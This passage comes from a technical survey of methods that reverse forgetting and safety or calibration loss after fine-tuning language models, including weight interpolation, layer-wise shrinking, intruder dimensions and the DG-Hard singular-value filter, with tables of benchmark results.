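| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| The same, after HMA | 11.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

All eight scores rose slightly. The win rate comes from a test of 805 prompts, so the two gains amount to about ten and two prompts, respectively. The comparison also omits the scores from before preference training, so readers can't calculate how much of the lost performance HMA recovered.

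Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, but it is unclear which model's share α represents in their experiments. In their formula, it is the RLHF model's share, so λ is also 0.2. That would mean discarding four fifths of the weight change from preference training and still winning slightly more comparisons than the fully trained model, which is possible if the training had changed the model far too much. They may instead have used α for the base model's share in the experiments, in which case λ would be 0.8. Their published code should show which they used, but until someone checks it, a developer following the recommendation should test both values.

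### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests before their release, and further fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the new data are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this with two chat models that are now old. They trained each for one pass through ordinary instruction data, then gave it 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of replies with the worst grade:

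| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

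If the cause is forgetting, averaging with the original chat model should help. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on reasoning, medical conversations, programming and the use of software tools, three times per task with different random seeds. They then interpolated between the weights from before and after fine-tuning. For each task, they tried nine values of the interpolation weight λ, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one that scored best on held-out data for that task. They didn't use safety data to choose λ, and the paper doesn't list the chosen values.

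Safety is measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful instructions that receive a reply the WildGuard classifier labels harmful. The instructions are plain requests without jailbreaking tricks. These results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 such requests. The medical and tool-use scores measure similarity to reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Target task | Target score: base, fine-tuned, averaged | Attack success rate: base, fine-tuned, averaged (%) | Healed |
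|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3, 67.8, 69.2 | 1.2, 12.4, 6.4 | 54% |
| Medical conversations | 52.4, 57.1, 57.4 | 1.2, 38.9, 4.1 | 92% |
| Programming | 71.6, 74.2, 75.3 | 1.2, 11.7, 4.3 | 71% |
| Tool use | 89.8, 89.9, 92.7 | 1.2, 3.5, 2.4 | 45% |

Averaging improved the target score in all four cases and reversed about half or more of the safety damage. Across all three models, it raised the target score in nine of the twelve combinations and lowered it by at most 0.3 points in the other three. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI fell in ten of the twelve. The evidence that averaging restores safety comes mostly from Llama, because fine-tuning had damaged the other two models less. Qwen's attack success rate was already 9.1% before fine-tuning, and averaging is unlikely to make a model much safer than its base.

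Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, were unreliable substitutes for averaging. On Llama's reasoning task, they raised the attack success rate from 12.4% to 30.7% and 36.0%, respectively. On the medical task, they lowered it from 38.9% to 32.2% and 31.4%, while averaging lowered it to 4.1%.

Choosing λ by target score alone is risky. Farn and colleagues also tried SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. The two paths nearly coincide for changes as small as those LoRA usually makes, yet on the medical task Llama had an attack success rate of 24.3% with SLERP and 4.1% with the straight line. The most likely explanation is that the search picked different values of λ for the two methods. Their target scores were almost the same, at 57.9 and 57.4, so comparing those scores would not have revealed the difference in safety. A developer with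 even a small set of harmful requests would do better to test the model on them at every λ.

Averaging also restored most of Llama's ability to follow exact instructions, which the reasoning and medical training had damaged most. Farn and colleagues used only harmless training data and models with up to nine billion parameters, and they did not test resistance to jailbreaks.

Fully restoring safety may be harder for models that started out very safe. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes another repair, which fully restored refusals in Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B but was less successful with two Llama 2 models. Those two had answered none of the harmful questions before fine-tuning, so even one harmful answer after the repair counted as incomplete recovery.

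### Variety of answers

A model that solves mathematics problems can make several attempts at each one, and a checker can then pick the best. This works only if the attempts differ. *Pass@1* is the probability that one attempt is correct, and *Pass@K* is the probability that at least one of K attempts is. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

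Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher Pass@1, at 60% compared with 50%. With four attempts per problem, the first model's score rises to 94%, but the second's stays at 60% because it repeats the same wrong answers.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that long SFT makes a model's attempts at the same problem less diverse. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on mathematics problems for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept improving, but Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked early and then fell. By the end, Gemma's attempts at a problem had converged towards a single line of reasoning, right or wrong.

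Their analysis relates this to how unevenly a model's errors are spread over the problems. For two attempts the relation is exact:

average Pass@2 = 1 − (average error² + variance of the error between problems)

In the example, the first model has an average error of 0.5 and no variance, which gives a Pass@2 of 75%. The second has an average error of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24, which gives 60%. For more than two attempts, a similar formula sets an upper limit on Pass@K. Long SFT lowers the average error but raises the variance. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model choose less probable words more often, lowers the variance but raises the average error.

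Averaging lowered both. Dang and colleagues averaged the latest checkpoint with one saved after the first epoch of SFT, usually at λ = 0.5, so the delta starts from an early fine-tuned model rather than the original model. At λ = 0.5, the average keeps all of the first epoch's weight change and half of the later change, so it risks less target-task performance than an average with the original model.

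On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the last checkpoint when a majority vote or a reward model chose among many attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. Dang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on general reasoning data and tested it on AIME24, a harder math competition. In this test, long SFT slowed the growth of Pass@K but did not reverse it. Averaging the final checkpoint with the one from epoch 3 still improved both Pass@1 and Pass@K, although AIME24 has only 30 problems.

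The averaged models were also better starting points for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own correct and incorrect attempts. They reached a higher Pass@1 with less data than models that started from the last SFT checkpoint or an early one. A model that never finds the right answer to a problem has no success to learn from. Dang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting with several equally good strategies, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms end up using only one. For one of these algorithms, they showed that penalizing movement away from the starting model prevents this collapse but cannot increase the variety of good strategies beyond what the starting model had. In that setting at least, lost variety has to be restored before reinforcement learning begins.

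### Honesty and calibration

Honesty here means that a model says so when it doesn't know something. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that SFT suppresses this behaviour more than it destroys the knowledge behind it. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a question-answering set, the model made up answers to many unanswerable questions. Yet a linear probe, even one trained on the model before fine-tuning, could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions by the fine-tuned model's internal activity. About 60 steps of training on suitable examples restored much of the honesty.

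Their repair returns some neurons to their earlier weights (λ = 0) and leaves the rest as fine-tuned (λ = 1). From 128 honesty examples and 128 target examples, it estimates how strongly each neuron affects each task, and ranks the neurons by

priority = honesty importance × log(honesty importance / target importance)

A neuron with importances of 4 and 1 scores 5.5, while one with 4 and 4 scores zero because restoring the second would probably harm the target task. The method selects the highest-scoring half of the neurons in each layer, then keeps only the 40% of layers where fine-tuning moved those neurons most, so it restores a fifth of the weights. Finally, it uses the Hessian, much as Model Tailor does, to adjust the restored weights to work with the neighbours that stayed fine-tuned.

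Shi and colleagues tested each part separately, on HotpotQA and on a set of medical exam questions called MedMCQA. Honesty in this table is the average F1 score on five tests, which rewards a model for recognising unanswerable questions without rejecting answerable ones:

| Repair | HotpotQA: honesty, target accuracy (%) | MedMCQA: honesty, target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0, 30.7 | 57.2, 10.3 |
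| Random fifth restored | 54.2, 29.7 | 58.7, 10.4 |
| Chosen fifth restored | 66.0, 30.4 | 65.7, 10.4 |
| Random fifth restored and adjusted | 65.4, 29.6 | 67.4, 10.3 |
| Chosen fifth restored and adjusted | 72.8, 30.3 | 73.0, 10.3 |

Restoring a random fifth of the weights did almost nothing. Choosing the right neurons and adjusting them contributed about equally, so part of the improvement comes from fitting weights to honesty examples rather than from shrinking the weight change. The repair took about four minutes on one GPU. Scores on the target tasks held up, but accuracy on MedMCQA was only 10%, so there was little skill to lose.

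The honesty gain is also less uniform than the averages suggest. On FalseQA, whose unanswerable questions rest on false premises, the gap between the HotpotQA model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23 to 18 points. Its F1 score rose anyway, probably because it refused more questions of both kinds. Shi and colleagues report recovering 33% of the lost honesty overall, but their main results omit the pre-fine-tuning scores needed to check this figure.

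Calibration is a related quality. A well-calibrated model that gives its answers 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and adds up the mismatches:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 40% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.5. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared pretrained models with their developers' chat versions, so the differences reflect all post-training, which can include reinforcement learning as well as SFT. On MMLU-Pro, a hard set of exam questions, the ECE of Gemma-3-12B rose from 0.02 to 0.53 while its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. All seven models in the comparison became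 much worse calibrated. On another test, average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

Interpolation reversed part of this. Halfway between the two Gemma models, ECE was 0.27, and accuracy was 44.1%, which was higher than in either original. The best averaged model also beat both originals at predicting how groups of people would divide their answers to survey questions and similar tasks, scoring 20.4 against 7.7 for the pretrained model and 18.2 for the chat model. *EpiCaR* (2026) later compared the same interpolation with a method that improves calibration during training.

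Temperature scaling is a safer option for a developer who only wants better calibration. It makes a model's probabilities less extreme without changing its weights or its preferred answer. Hu and colleagues object that it needs labelled examples for each task and cannot raise accuracy or improve free-form writing. Those are good reasons to prefer averaging when a developer also wants higher accuracy and better writing, but not when calibration is the only problem.

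### A repair in a released model

Hugging Face used interpolation in its published recipe for *SmolLM3* (2025), an open model with three billion weights that handles texts of up to 128,000 tokens. After preference training, the model did worse on RULER, a test of using information from long texts. Its developers traced the loss to an earlier stage that had taught the model to reason step by step. The preference data probably contributed too, since they contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens.

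Hugging Face averaged several preference-trained checkpoints, then merged the result with an earlier checkpoint that was still good at long texts, giving the earlier one a weight of 0.1 (λ = 0.9). The merged model, which the company released, recovered the base model's RULER score. Hugging Face says performance held up across a wide range of tasks but gives no scores for the model just before the merge, so it is unknown whether, or how much, the merge weakened other skills.

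### One scaling factor for several aims

No single λ was best for everything. Hu and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-12B show the conflict in one model. They used SLERP, and straight-line interpolation gave nearly the same scores:

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Following instructions, IFEval (%) | Competition mathematics (%) | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
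| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.17 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat model) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

Exam accuracy peaks near the middle, calibration is best at λ = 0, and the other three measures are best at λ = 1. Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a simple default, but at that value the model loses half its gain in following instructions and almost all its gain on ToxiGen. Even λ = 0.9 keeps only 35% of the ToxiGen gain. Qwen2.5-7B's ToxiGen score fell just as abruptly, from 82.8 to 58.1 at λ = 0.9. All nine merged Qwen models scored below the pretrained original's 60.3, although Hu and colleagues state that no merged model is less safe than its original.

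Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a measure of toxic output, but in the standard version of the testing software they used, the model classifies statements as hateful or not. If they ran that version, the drop shows that the merged models became worse at labelling hateful statements, but it isn't direct evidence that they wrote more of them or refused fewer harmful requests.

Farn and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Safety improved as the weights moved back because their base was a chat model that already refused harmful requests. That model also followed instructions well, so one λ could help restore both safety and instruction following. Hu and colleagues' base was a raw pretrained model that did neither, so moving towards it improved calibration but weakened both. A developer who wants to repair a fine-tuned chat model without losing its safety training should therefore measure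 the delta from the chat model.

The best λ also depends on the model, even with the same kind of base. These figures follow from Hu and colleagues' scores at λ = 0.9, with the pretrained model as the base:

| Model | Calibration damage healed on MMLU-Pro | Gain kept in following instructions | Gain kept in competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 20% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31% | 95% | 100% |
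| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 65% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 48% | 67% |

Removing a tenth of the weight change almost completely repaired Llama's calibration but erased half of its gain in instruction-following. The same reduction left Gemma's instruction-following nearly intact and improved its calibration only slightly. Some of the instruction-following scores are unreliable. Linear merges of Qwen2.5-7B scored 50% at λ = 0.5, 33% at 0.6 and 57% at 0.9, while the nearly identical SLERP merges stayed between 51% and 58% over that range.

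Published values of λ are therefore hard to transfer to a setup with a different starting checkpoint. SmolLM3's 0.9 is a share of the distance from a checkpoint saved before most of the post-training, while Dang and colleagues' 0.5 is a share of the distance from a checkpoint already one epoch into SFT.

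## Shrinking chosen layers and directions (2024–2026)

Interpolation shrinks the whole delta equally, and sparsification selects individual entries. Later methods shrink larger units, such as layers or patterns of change across an entire weight matrix. They can beat interpolation only if the gains and the damage from fine-tuning are in different parts of the delta, so their results are also evidence about where forgetting happens.

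### Shrinking by depth

Lin and colleagues had found that shrinking the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the scores on old tasks. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, built a similar idea into a formula. The share of the weight change that a layer keeps rises in a straight line, from γ in the first layer to 1 in the last. For layer ℓ of L,

λ = γ + (1 − γ) × (ℓ − 1) / (L − 1)

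In a model with 12 layers and γ = 0.2, the first layer keeps 20% of its change, the sixth keeps 56% and the last keeps all of it.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP model on each of eight image tasks, then tested each result on the other seven. On average, fine-tuning raised the score on the target task from 48.3% to 90.5% and lowered the score on the other tasks from 48.3% to 38.0%. LiNeS raised the score on the other tasks back to 48.0%, recovering 97% of the loss, and left the target score at 90.3%. Shrinking the weight changes in the layers nearest the output instead gave worse scores on both the target and the other tasks. The usual explanation is that early layers detect general features that every task needs, while later layers specialise.

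For this experiment, Wang and colleagues chose γ separately for each model by weighing its target score against its scores on the other tasks. A developer who doesn't know which old abilities to protect can't choose γ this way. However, a fixed setting that kept half of the change in the first layer and all of it in the last raised the average accuracy of 70 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, both on ImageNet and on the shifted tests.

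### Breaking a matrix into directions

Other methods look inside each matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

Δ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern, often called a direction, responds to one combination of inputs, v, and adds to one combination of outputs, u. Its *singular value*, s, is its strength. The input combinations are at right angles to one another, and so are the output combinations. The squared singular values add up to the squared length of the matrix.

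Suppose a delta has the rows (0.21, 0.19) and (0.19, 0.21). It is the sum of a strong pattern that raises all four weights by 0.20 and a weak one that raises two of them by 0.01 and lowers the other two by 0.01. Their singular values are 0.40 and 0.02, respectively. Deleting the weak pattern leaves four entries of 0.20. Neither TIES nor FAPM could produce this result, because they either keep an entry unchanged or set it to zero.

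### New strong directions after LoRA

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, applied SVD to the full weight matrices instead of the delta. After full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, the ten strongest directions in a matrix almost always resembled directions in the base model. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled no direction in the base model. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these *intruder dimensions*.

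They call a direction in the fine-tuned matrix an intruder if its cosine similarity to every base direction is below a chosen threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Intruders can exist even when the base directions cover the whole space, because an intruder can be a mixture of thousands of them. An equal mixture of 4,096 directions has a similarity of only 1/√4096, or 0.016, to each.

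Shuttleworth and colleagues found that models with more intruders tended to forget more. When they trained RoBERTa, a small language model, at several learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.97. In Llama-2-7B it was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with target accuracy in either model, which suggested that developers could shrink intruders without losing much of the new skill.

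To test this, they shrank the strongest intruder in each weight matrix. They measured forgetting as the rise in error on text similar to the pretraining data. The table gives percentage changes relative to the unrepaired Llama-2-7B model. Rank is the maximum number of directions in a LoRA delta.

| Fine-tuning data and LoRA rank | 70% of intruder kept: forgetting, target accuracy | 30% kept: forgetting, target accuracy |
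|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 16 | −28.2, −2.7 | −46.5, −15.0 |
| Mathematics, 64 | −14.2, +0.3 | −29.1, −5.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | −15.5, +0.5 | −33.3, −0.1 |
| Code, 16 | −13.2, −0.1 | −37.5, −1.6 |
| Code, 64 | −4.3, +0.3 | −12.7, −5.0 |
| Code, 256 | −7.0, −0.9 | −12.8, −4.3 |

Mild shrinking reversed little of the forgetting, though it also had little effect on target accuracy. Stronger shrinking reversed more, but in one case it reduced target accuracy by 15%. Even then, more than half of the forgetting remained. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank base directions of similar strength, and forgetting increased. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting in LoRA models, but not that they cause all of it.

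*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts from the base weights alone how strong a LoRA update must be before an intruder appears. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82.2% of layers. With updates of equal length, layers past the predicted threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it.

### DG-Hard

Abro and Tahir's repair, DG-Hard, published in May 2026, rests on almost the opposite idea. Abro and Tahir assume that a delta is the sum of two parts:

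Δ = signal + noise

DG-Hard keeps the signal in the weight change, a small number of strong directions that carry the new skill, and deletes the rest as noise. The noise comes from training on thousands of small batches of examples, each of which pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. The training objective doesn't penalize pushes that leave the target task unaffected, so they accumulate and may disturb other abilities.

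Random matrix theory provides the dividing line. If the entries of an n × n matrix are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, and n is large, essentially all its singular values fall below 2σ√n. A direction stronger than that probably reflects some structure. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, proved that the best cutoff is slightly higher:

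cutoff = (4/√3) × σ√n ≈ 2.309 × σ√n

A direction just above the noise limit is so contaminated that keeping it adds more error than deleting it.

The noise level σ is unknown, but the median singular value reveals it. In a large square matrix of pure noise, the median is about 0.808 × σ√n. A few strong directions among thousands hardly move the median, so the same relation should hold for the delta. Dividing 2.309 by 0.808 removes σ from the formula:

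cutoff ≈ 2.858 × median singular value

The multiplier is smaller for matrices that aren't square, about 2.0 for one with 3,072 columns and 8,192 rows. DG-Hard then repairs each matrix in four steps:

1. Subtract the base matrix from the fine-tuned matrix to get the delta.
2. Split the delta into directions with SVD.
3. Delete every direction whose singular value is not above the cutoff.
4. Add the remaining directions, at full strength, to the base matrix.

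Suppose the singular values are 9, 4, 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The median is 1, so the cutoff is 2.858, and DG-Hard keeps only 9 and 4. Their squares add up to 97, out of 99 for all five values, so the repaired delta keeps 98% of the squared total.

DG-Hard removes far more than this from real models. In one Llama matrix, it kept 30 of 3,072 directions. For Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned on Winogrande, the repaired delta was 31% as long as the original, or 10% of its squared length. For Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on MedQA, it was 19% as long, or about 3% of the squared length. By DG-Hard's definition, over 90% of the squared length of both weight changes was noise.

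The repair needs no data or tuning, and took at most three minutes on one GPU for these models. But Gavish and Donoho's proof is about minimizing the squared error in reconstructing a matrix, when the true matrix has few directions and the noise is independent. It does not imply that the deleted directions harm a language model or that the remaining ones help it. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that DG-Hard can fail when a useful skill is spread over many weak directions.

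### DG-Hard compared with interpolation

Abro and Tahir compared DG-Hard with other repairs on the two models, seven tasks and nine outside tests described earlier. Interpolation was the closest competitor:

| Measure | DG-Hard (%) | Interpolation, λ = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Healed | 80.9 | 76.3 |
| Preserved | 73.1 | 55.8 |
| Unchanged tests that stayed free of new damage | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| Task retention | 97.3 | 97.5 |
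| Combined score | 83.3 | 76.4 |

DG-Hard's 4.6-point lead over interpolation in healing is doubtful. It is smaller than DG-Hard's reported margin of error (5.0 points) and barely larger than interpolation's (4.4). It also comes entirely from tests whose scores had fallen by less than ten points, where the healed percentage is least reliable. On the 11 tests with larger falls, interpolation healed 96% on average and DG-Hard 92%.

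DG-Hard's lead is clearer in preserving gains, though some of those gains may matter little. Seven of the 12 largest are Qwen's gains on HellaSwag, which probably reflect practice in giving short answers more than better common sense. DG-Hard kept 83% of Qwen's HellaSwag gain after training on WikiQA and 95% after training on Winogrande, while interpolation kept only about a quarter in each case.

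DG-Hard also did slightly more new harm than interpolation. Of the 41 tests that fine-tuning had left unchanged, DG-Hard left six at least three points below the base model, and interpolation left four. The worst case was Qwen fine-tuned on ReClor, a set of logic questions. Fine-tuning had left its TriviaQA score within three points of the base model's 47.7%, but DG-Hard lowered it to 28.9%.

The ranking also depended on the model. Abro and Tahir scored the methods in each of the 14 cases by balancing performance on the target task against average performance outside it. DG-Hard scored higher in six of the seven Qwen cases and tied in the other. In the Llama cases, interpolation scored higher in four, DG-Hard scored higher in one, and they tied in two. All the interpolation results use λ = 0.5, so the study compares two default settings. Testing several values of λ might narrow the gap.

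On the MedQA model, whose mathematical ability had collapsed, the two repairs were almost equally good:

| Test | Base (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Interpolation (%) | DG-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (target) | 63.1 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| GSM8K | 93.0 | 1.1 | 85.9 | 81.6 |
| Math-500 | 53.2 | 26.4 | 59.2 | 60.0 |
| TriviaQA | 47.7 | 36.7 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| IFEval | 34.6 | 30.3 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
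| MNLI | 84.6 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 86.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| MMLU | 60.4 | 75.5 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| HellaSwag | 50.6 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 88.2 |

In the study's most severe case of forgetting, halving every weight change (interpolation) worked at least as well as choosing directions (DG-Hard). Interpolation reversed 92.3% of the damage on GSM8K and DG-Hard reversed 87.6%, a difference of 57 questions out of 1,319. Neither method lowered the score on the target task.

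### Which matrices to filter

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes the information at each word. Abro and Tahir found that two of the three feed-forward matrices, called gate and up, held most of the supposed noise in both models. They then applied DG-Hard to different groups of matrices in the Qwen model fine-tuned on Winogrande. The length in the table is relative to the full delta:

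| Repair | Length | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Winogrande, target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 57.1 | 63.1 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
| DG-Hard, all matrices | 0.31 | 87.7 | 73.9 | 85.0 | 89.4 |
| DG-Hard, feed-forward only | 0.63 | 89.2 | 72.6 | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| DG-Hard, gate and up only | 0.78 | 87.6 | 67.7 | 87.0 | 89.6 |
| DG-Hard, attention only | 0.97 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 87.2 | 89.7 |
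| DG-Hard, adjusted to half length | 0.50 | 90.3 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 91.1 | 81.7 | 60.9 | 85.7 |

Filtering only the gate and up matrices restored most of the mathematical ability and kept 78% of the delta's length. Filtering only attention restored almost none of that ability and worsened the science score.

Abro and Tahir conclude that the feed-forward matrices have to be repaired. But their comparison is uneven, because the attention filter removed only about 7% of the delta's squared length, while the feed-forward filter removed 60%. The attention filter also selected matrices by a name that seems to exclude Qwen's linear attention blocks, which are a large part of its attention system. They repeated the test on Llama after MedQA training, but the GSM8K score had dropped too little to tell the filters apart.

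### Refusals after DG-Hard

Both base models were already trained to refuse harmful requests. Abro and Tahir tested whether DG-Hard would restore refusals that harmless fine-tuning had weakened, using harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless requests that sound dangerous from XSTest. Each cell gives the share refused by the base, fine-tuned and repaired model:

| Model and fine-tuning task | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
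|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Winogrande | 96.0, 81.0, 94.5 | 2.8, 0.8, 1.2 |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0, 100.0, 97.0 | 2.8, 15.6, 4.0 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 95.0, 99.5, 91.5 | 2.0, 4.4, 1.2 |
| Llama, Winogrande | 88.0, 75.5, 84.0 | 8.0, 3.6, 5.6 |
| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5, 84.5, 87.5 | 7.6, 4.4, 6.8 |
| Llama, MedQA | 87.5, 79.0, 84.0 | 7.6, 4.0, 5.2 |

Fine-tuning weakened refusals in four of the six models, and DG-Hard reversed 59% to 100% of that loss. WikiQA training made Qwen too cautious, and DG-Hard corrected most of that as well. When Qwen was trained on MedQA, however, the repaired model refused fewer harmful requests than either the base or the fine-tuned model.

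Small differences in this table mean little, because the same Qwen base model appears three times with scores of 95.0%, 96.0% and 97.0%. Abro and Tahir also graded how harmful the answers were. In the two Llama models whose harmfulness rose most, DG-Hard reversed about half of the rise. The paper reports no safety results for interpolation, so this experiment cannot show that choosing directions restores refusals better than shrinking the whole delta. Farn and colleagues had already used plain interpolation to restore most of Llama's refusals after medical training.

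### Which directions do the damage?

Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute forgetting to strong new directions, called intruders, while Abro and Tahir attribute it to the weak directions in the weight change. These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different matrices and different kinds of training. Intruders are strong relative to the whole weight matrix, while DG-Hard ranks directions within the much smaller weight change. Intruders are also common after LoRA but almost absent after full fine-tuning, and DG-Hard was designed to repair fully fine-tuned models.

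A LoRA model can forget even though its weight change has no weak remainder. A rank-16 LoRA delta has at most 16 directions, so in a matrix with thousands of possible directions, the median singular value is zero. The DG-Hard cutoff is then also zero, and the method would keep the entire delta, apart from any rounding errors. Yet in Abro and Tahir's tests, LoRA training on MedQA lowered Qwen's ARC-Challenge score from 86.4% to 75.3%, and training on Winogrande lowered its HellaSwag score from 50.6% to 6.1%. Random guessing on HellaSwag would give about 25%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form.

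The same tests also provide some support for the weak-remainder explanation. After LoRA training on MedQA, Qwen scored 73.2% on MedQA and still scored 90.2% on GSM8K. After full fine-tuning, it scored 75.3% on MedQA and 1.1% on GSM8K. The LoRA model learned nearly as much medicine without the remainder, and it kept its math ability. But its HellaSwag score also barely changed, so it had not picked up the same answering habits as the fully fine-tuned model, and those habits could have caused the drop in math instead.

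A third explanation is that strength matters less than which abilities a direction disturbs. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the standard approximation for a small weight change near the lowest point of the old task's loss:

damage ≈ ½ × Δᵀ H Δ

H is the Hessian, the measure of curvature that Model Tailor also uses. If the directions do not interact, the loss added by each is half the curvature along it times its squared length. Suppose a delta has one strong direction of length 4 and 1,000 weak ones of length 0.2, and the curvature is 0.01 everywhere. The strong direction adds ½ × 0.01 × 16 = 0.08 to the loss, and the weak ones together add ½ × 0.01 × 40 = 0.20. If the curvature along the strong direction were 0.1 instead, that direction would add 0.80, four times as much as the weak ones together. Both explanations can therefore be right, for different models or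 even for different layers of one model.

Other studies also suggest that a direction's strength is a poor guide to what it does. *Least but not Last* (2026) found that training either the strongest or the weakest directions of the base weights caused more forgetting than training those in between. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats directions both weaker and stronger than the noise range as possible learned structure.

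*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) tested the effect of deleting the weakest directions from BERT models before or after fine-tuning on BoolQ. Deleting them before fine-tuning made little difference to the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it severely, so fine-tuning had evidently put something useful there. The experiment deleted directions from the full weights, and a direction that is weak in the full weights may be strong in the delta, so the result does not refute DG-Hard.

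A direct test would be to split one delta at the DG-Hard cutoff and add each part to the base model separately. Abro and Tahir have built the model with only the strong part, which keeps most of the gains and shows little of the damage, but they do not report a model with only the weak part. If that model forgets as badly as the fully fine-tuned one, the weak part is enough to cause the damage. Otherwise, the damage depends on the two parts acting together or on how far the weights have moved in total.

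Two controls would help separate these possibilities. One is a random matrix with the same singular values as the weak part, which would show whether any noise of that size does the same harm. The other is a LoRA model with such noise added to its delta. If its old abilities collapsed while its target score held steady, that would be strong evidence for Abro and Tahir's explanation.

The results of their half-length experiment are mixed. It kept a longer delta than standard DG-Hard, presumably by lowering the cutoff and restoring some weak directions. GSM8K then rose by 2.6 points and ARC-Challenge by 1.4, although restoring harmful noise should have lowered both. But restoring the rest of the delta lowered GSM8K by 33 points. The weakest directions may cause most of the damage, or the model may tolerate a change of half the original length but not the full length.

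### A gate that adjusts the delta for each token

The repairs described so far give every input the same weights. SCALE, from September 2026, instead adjusts the delta for each token. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, first fine-tune a model with LoRA, then freeze both the base weights and the delta. They attach a small gate to each matrix that has a LoRA delta:

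output = base output + λ × delta output

The gate calculates λ from the matrix's current input. Within preset limits, it can shrink the delta's effect (λ between 0 and 1), reverse it (below 0) or amplify it (above 1). With limits of −6 and 3, a neutral gate gives λ = 1, a gate halfway to its lower limit gives −2.5, and a gate halfway to its upper limit gives 2.

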